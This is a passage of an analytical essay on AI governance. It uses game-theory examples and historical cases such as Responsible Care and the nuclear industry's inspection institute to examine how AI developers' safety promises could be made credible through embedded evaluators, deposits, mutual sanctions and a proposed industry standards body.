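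Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both her complaint and OpenAI's reply that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The two sides can dispute whether the access is adequate because "employee-like" has no agreed meaning. If Altman had promised that evaluators could read the same messages as OpenAI's safety staff, it would be clearer whether he had kept his promise.

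A common scale could settle such arguments in advance. AVERI, an organisation Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If the industry adopted such a scale, a developer could promise an audit at a particular level by a particular date.

Even a short stay can give outsiders more access than they had before. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

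### Can a company choose its own examiner?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator discovers 80% of breaches and wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time. If it publishes everything it finds, a bad report has a likelihood ratio of 16. If it withholds half the breaches it discovers, the ratio is 8, still higher than the 5 in the earlier example. But if it reports only one in eight, the ratio falls to 2 and the reports no longer deter breaches.

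Money can make an evaluator even more lenient. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against commercial ties like this. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

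An evaluator can partly protect itself by disclosing when a developer has restricted what it can say. Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Suppose OpenAI would refuse to confirm 60% of the statements that reveal a breach and 10% of those that don't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance of a breach should raise that to 86% after a refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

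This right helps only if employees talk to the evaluators. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo can speak to freely, and Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz expects this to discourage others from speaking, whether or not the firings were justified. All three consider the new scheme a retreat from Altman's promise.

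The evaluators also can't make anyone respond to what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) interviews Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement to fix the faults they discover. Rubio-Licht concludes that evaluations without consequences become symbolic, as the trust game would predict.

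### Deposits that a developer can lose

A developer can deposit money with an independent holder, who gives it to a charity if the developer breaks its promise. The deposit adds to the developer's loss even if no customer leaves.

Suppose the developer's discount factor is 0.4, below the 0.5 that the trust game requires. It gains 1 by breaking the promise and loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, today. Breaking the promise therefore leaves it ahead by a third, so a deposit of one third is enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile if the developer would lose the deposit at once. If the holder takes a round to decide, the deposit has to be about 0.83, because the developer values a loss in the next round at only 40% of its size.

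A large enough deposit can deter a developer that doesn't care about the future at all, but it can't make up for poor evidence. If reports are bad 10% of the time after a kept promise and 50% of the time after a breach, an honest developer would sometimes lose its deposit and would average only 1.75 per release, the same as when the audience punishes bad reports by withdrawing its trust. However, the charity receives any lost deposit, whereas nobody benefits when customers stop using a trustworthy supplier.

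The most expensive promises would need an enormous deposit. Anthropic's roughly $210 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sale would cover the estimated $16 billion loss from a six-week pause, but not the $260 billion loss from a two-year pause. A promise to publish a system card on time would need a much smaller deposit, since breaking it saves very little.

People may also start to treat the deposit as the price of breaking the promise. If customers feel that paying settles the matter, they may keep trusting the developer, and the deposit in the example would then have to cover the whole gain of 1 instead of a third of it. Someone would also have to rule on whether the developer broke the promise, which would have been difficult in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

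Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required a deposit, so the case for deposits is theoretical. A developer's offer to make one would be evidence that it intends to keep its promise. A developer that is sure to keep a clear promise gives up only the interest on the money, while one that expects to break it expects to lose the whole sum. Observers should trust a company's promise a little less if it refuses to put up a deposit it can easily afford.

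### Agreements with sanctions

Developers could also agree to sanction one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such agreements to the two-developer race in which unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Before the race, each developer can offer to work safely in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both offer, and each then gives up a small part of its payoff. A developer that signs and then works unsafely may face a sanction that slows it down, but one that refuses to sign faces no sanction for unsafe work.

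The model contains five strategies, here with descriptive names:

| Strategy | Offers an agreement | If both sign | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Works safely and punishes cheats | Works unsafely |
| Signer | Yes | Works safely but leaves punishment to others | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | – | Works safely |
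| Open risk-taker | No | – | Works unsafely |

The race is again short, so the prize matters far more than the income developers earn during the race. Han and colleagues calculate which strategies become common in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more.

Which developers prevail depends on the risk that unsafe work leads to a setback. Open risk-takers prevail when the risk is low, enforcers when it is moderate, and independent safe developers when it is high. In the original race, developers worked unsafely at moderate risk even though all of them would have done better by working safely. Unsafe work in this range is less common than when developers can punish each other but can't make agreements. The results are similar if an outside institution imposes the sanctions.

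The agreement would achieve little without the sanction, because signing it doesn't change what each developer can win. At a 60% risk of a setback, a developer would still earn more by cheating. But a sanction that slows a cheating developer by one step per round would cut its speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and a safe competitor moving at 1 step per round would soon overtake it.

Punishing a cheat also must not slow the enforcer too much. An enforcer that normally moves one step per round still beats the cheat if punishing slows it by 0.3 steps, but it stops moving and loses if punishing slows it by a full step. Han and colleagues find that some cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient. The model therefore supports commitments with effective sanctions, which the White House, Seoul and Paris commitments lack.

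The paper suggests that damage to a cheat's public reputation could serve as the sanction. That would require customers, investors or governments to respond strongly enough to slow the developer down, and they have mostly not done so. Competitors have few lawful ways to slow each other down. The model also assumes that competitors can see who is working unsafely.

Han and colleagues present the freedom not to sign as an advantage, because punishing every unsafe developer would discourage useful risk-taking when the danger is low. But in their model, a setback wipes out only the earnings of the developer that took the risk. If an accident also harmed the public, unsafe work would be desirable in fewer cases, and leaving it unpunished would be harder to defend.

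### Promises that depend on competitors

In this model, signers and enforcers work safely only with a developer that has also signed. At a 60% risk of a setback, this condition saves a developer 0.3 of the prize when its competitor works unsafely, because the developer doesn't have to be careful alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do, though partly as a way out of earlier promises.

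A developer whose promise depends on what its competitors do needs a reliable way to find out what they are doing. Suppose it promises to keep a safeguard as long as five competitors keep theirs, and at each release each competitor has an independent 10% chance of being falsely reported as cheating. The chance of at least one false report is then 41%, so the developer would drop its safeguard after two or three releases on average, even if all five competitors had kept theirs. If the chance of a false report were 1% per competitor, the safeguard would last about twenty releases.

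In September, Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports. Such tests could show whether a competitor's finished model refuses dangerous requests. They would reveal less about how fast the competitor is training its next model, which matters more to a developer deciding whether to slow down.

Evaluators who work inside several companies could provide better evidence. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to the Reuters report, one measure under discussion in October would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to assure each company that the other was keeping its side of a bargain.

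### Can an industry police itself?

When outsiders can't tell companies apart, they judge each one partly by what the others do. In Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputation, people see a group member's own record only imperfectly, so a new member of a group with a bad reputation gains little by behaving well. The group can then keep behaving badly long after the members who caused that reputation have left.

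A collective reputation may weaken or strengthen the incentive to keep a promise. Suppose there are six developers, and the audience knows how many of them break their promises but not which ones. If one does, the chance that each developer keeps its promise falls from 100% to 83% in the audience's eyes. A customer who needs at least a 50% chance still trusts all six, so the developer that broke its promise loses no trust from that customer. A government that needs at least a 90% chance stops trusting any of them. This gives the other five a strong reason to stop the first from breaking its promise, but they can act on it only if they have some means of doing so.

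The American chemical industry tried to repair its collective reputation after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s its trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members were improving no faster. The programme had no explicit sanctions, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving the work to others.

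After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every plant about once every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. In 1988 the institute sharply criticised the management of the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's top executives soon left.

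Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the following two decades. The institute was not solely responsible, because the government also tightened its rules and could close a dangerous plant, as it had done at Peach Bottom. Nuclear operators also had an easier task than AI developers would, because most supplied their own region without competitors. An operator that took longer over repairs didn't lose customers to a less careful one.

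Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up their own industry standards body. The talks began after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The body he proposed would test advanced models before release, and he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Industry would pay for it, and the government would oversee it.

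Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report that the three companies wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. By late September they planned to go ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers had not been specified, and the companies had apparently not launched it by early December.

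Certification could help with one weakness of current evaluations, because a developer would have to choose its examiner from a list that it didn't draw up alone. Inspections by certified auditors would also make the body more like the nuclear institute. But without sanctions, the body would have the same defect as Responsible Care. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and expulsion puts most brokers out of business because American law requires them to belong. An AI developer that left a voluntary body, or never joined, could go on selling its models. Meta might not join, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

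Sanctions would raise a different objection, because a body that can punish developers can also use that power against smaller competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Independent inspectors and a right of appeal to a government agency would partly address this concern. The nuclear operators also had a regulator that could act if their institute was too lenient, but the three AI companies plan to do without one.
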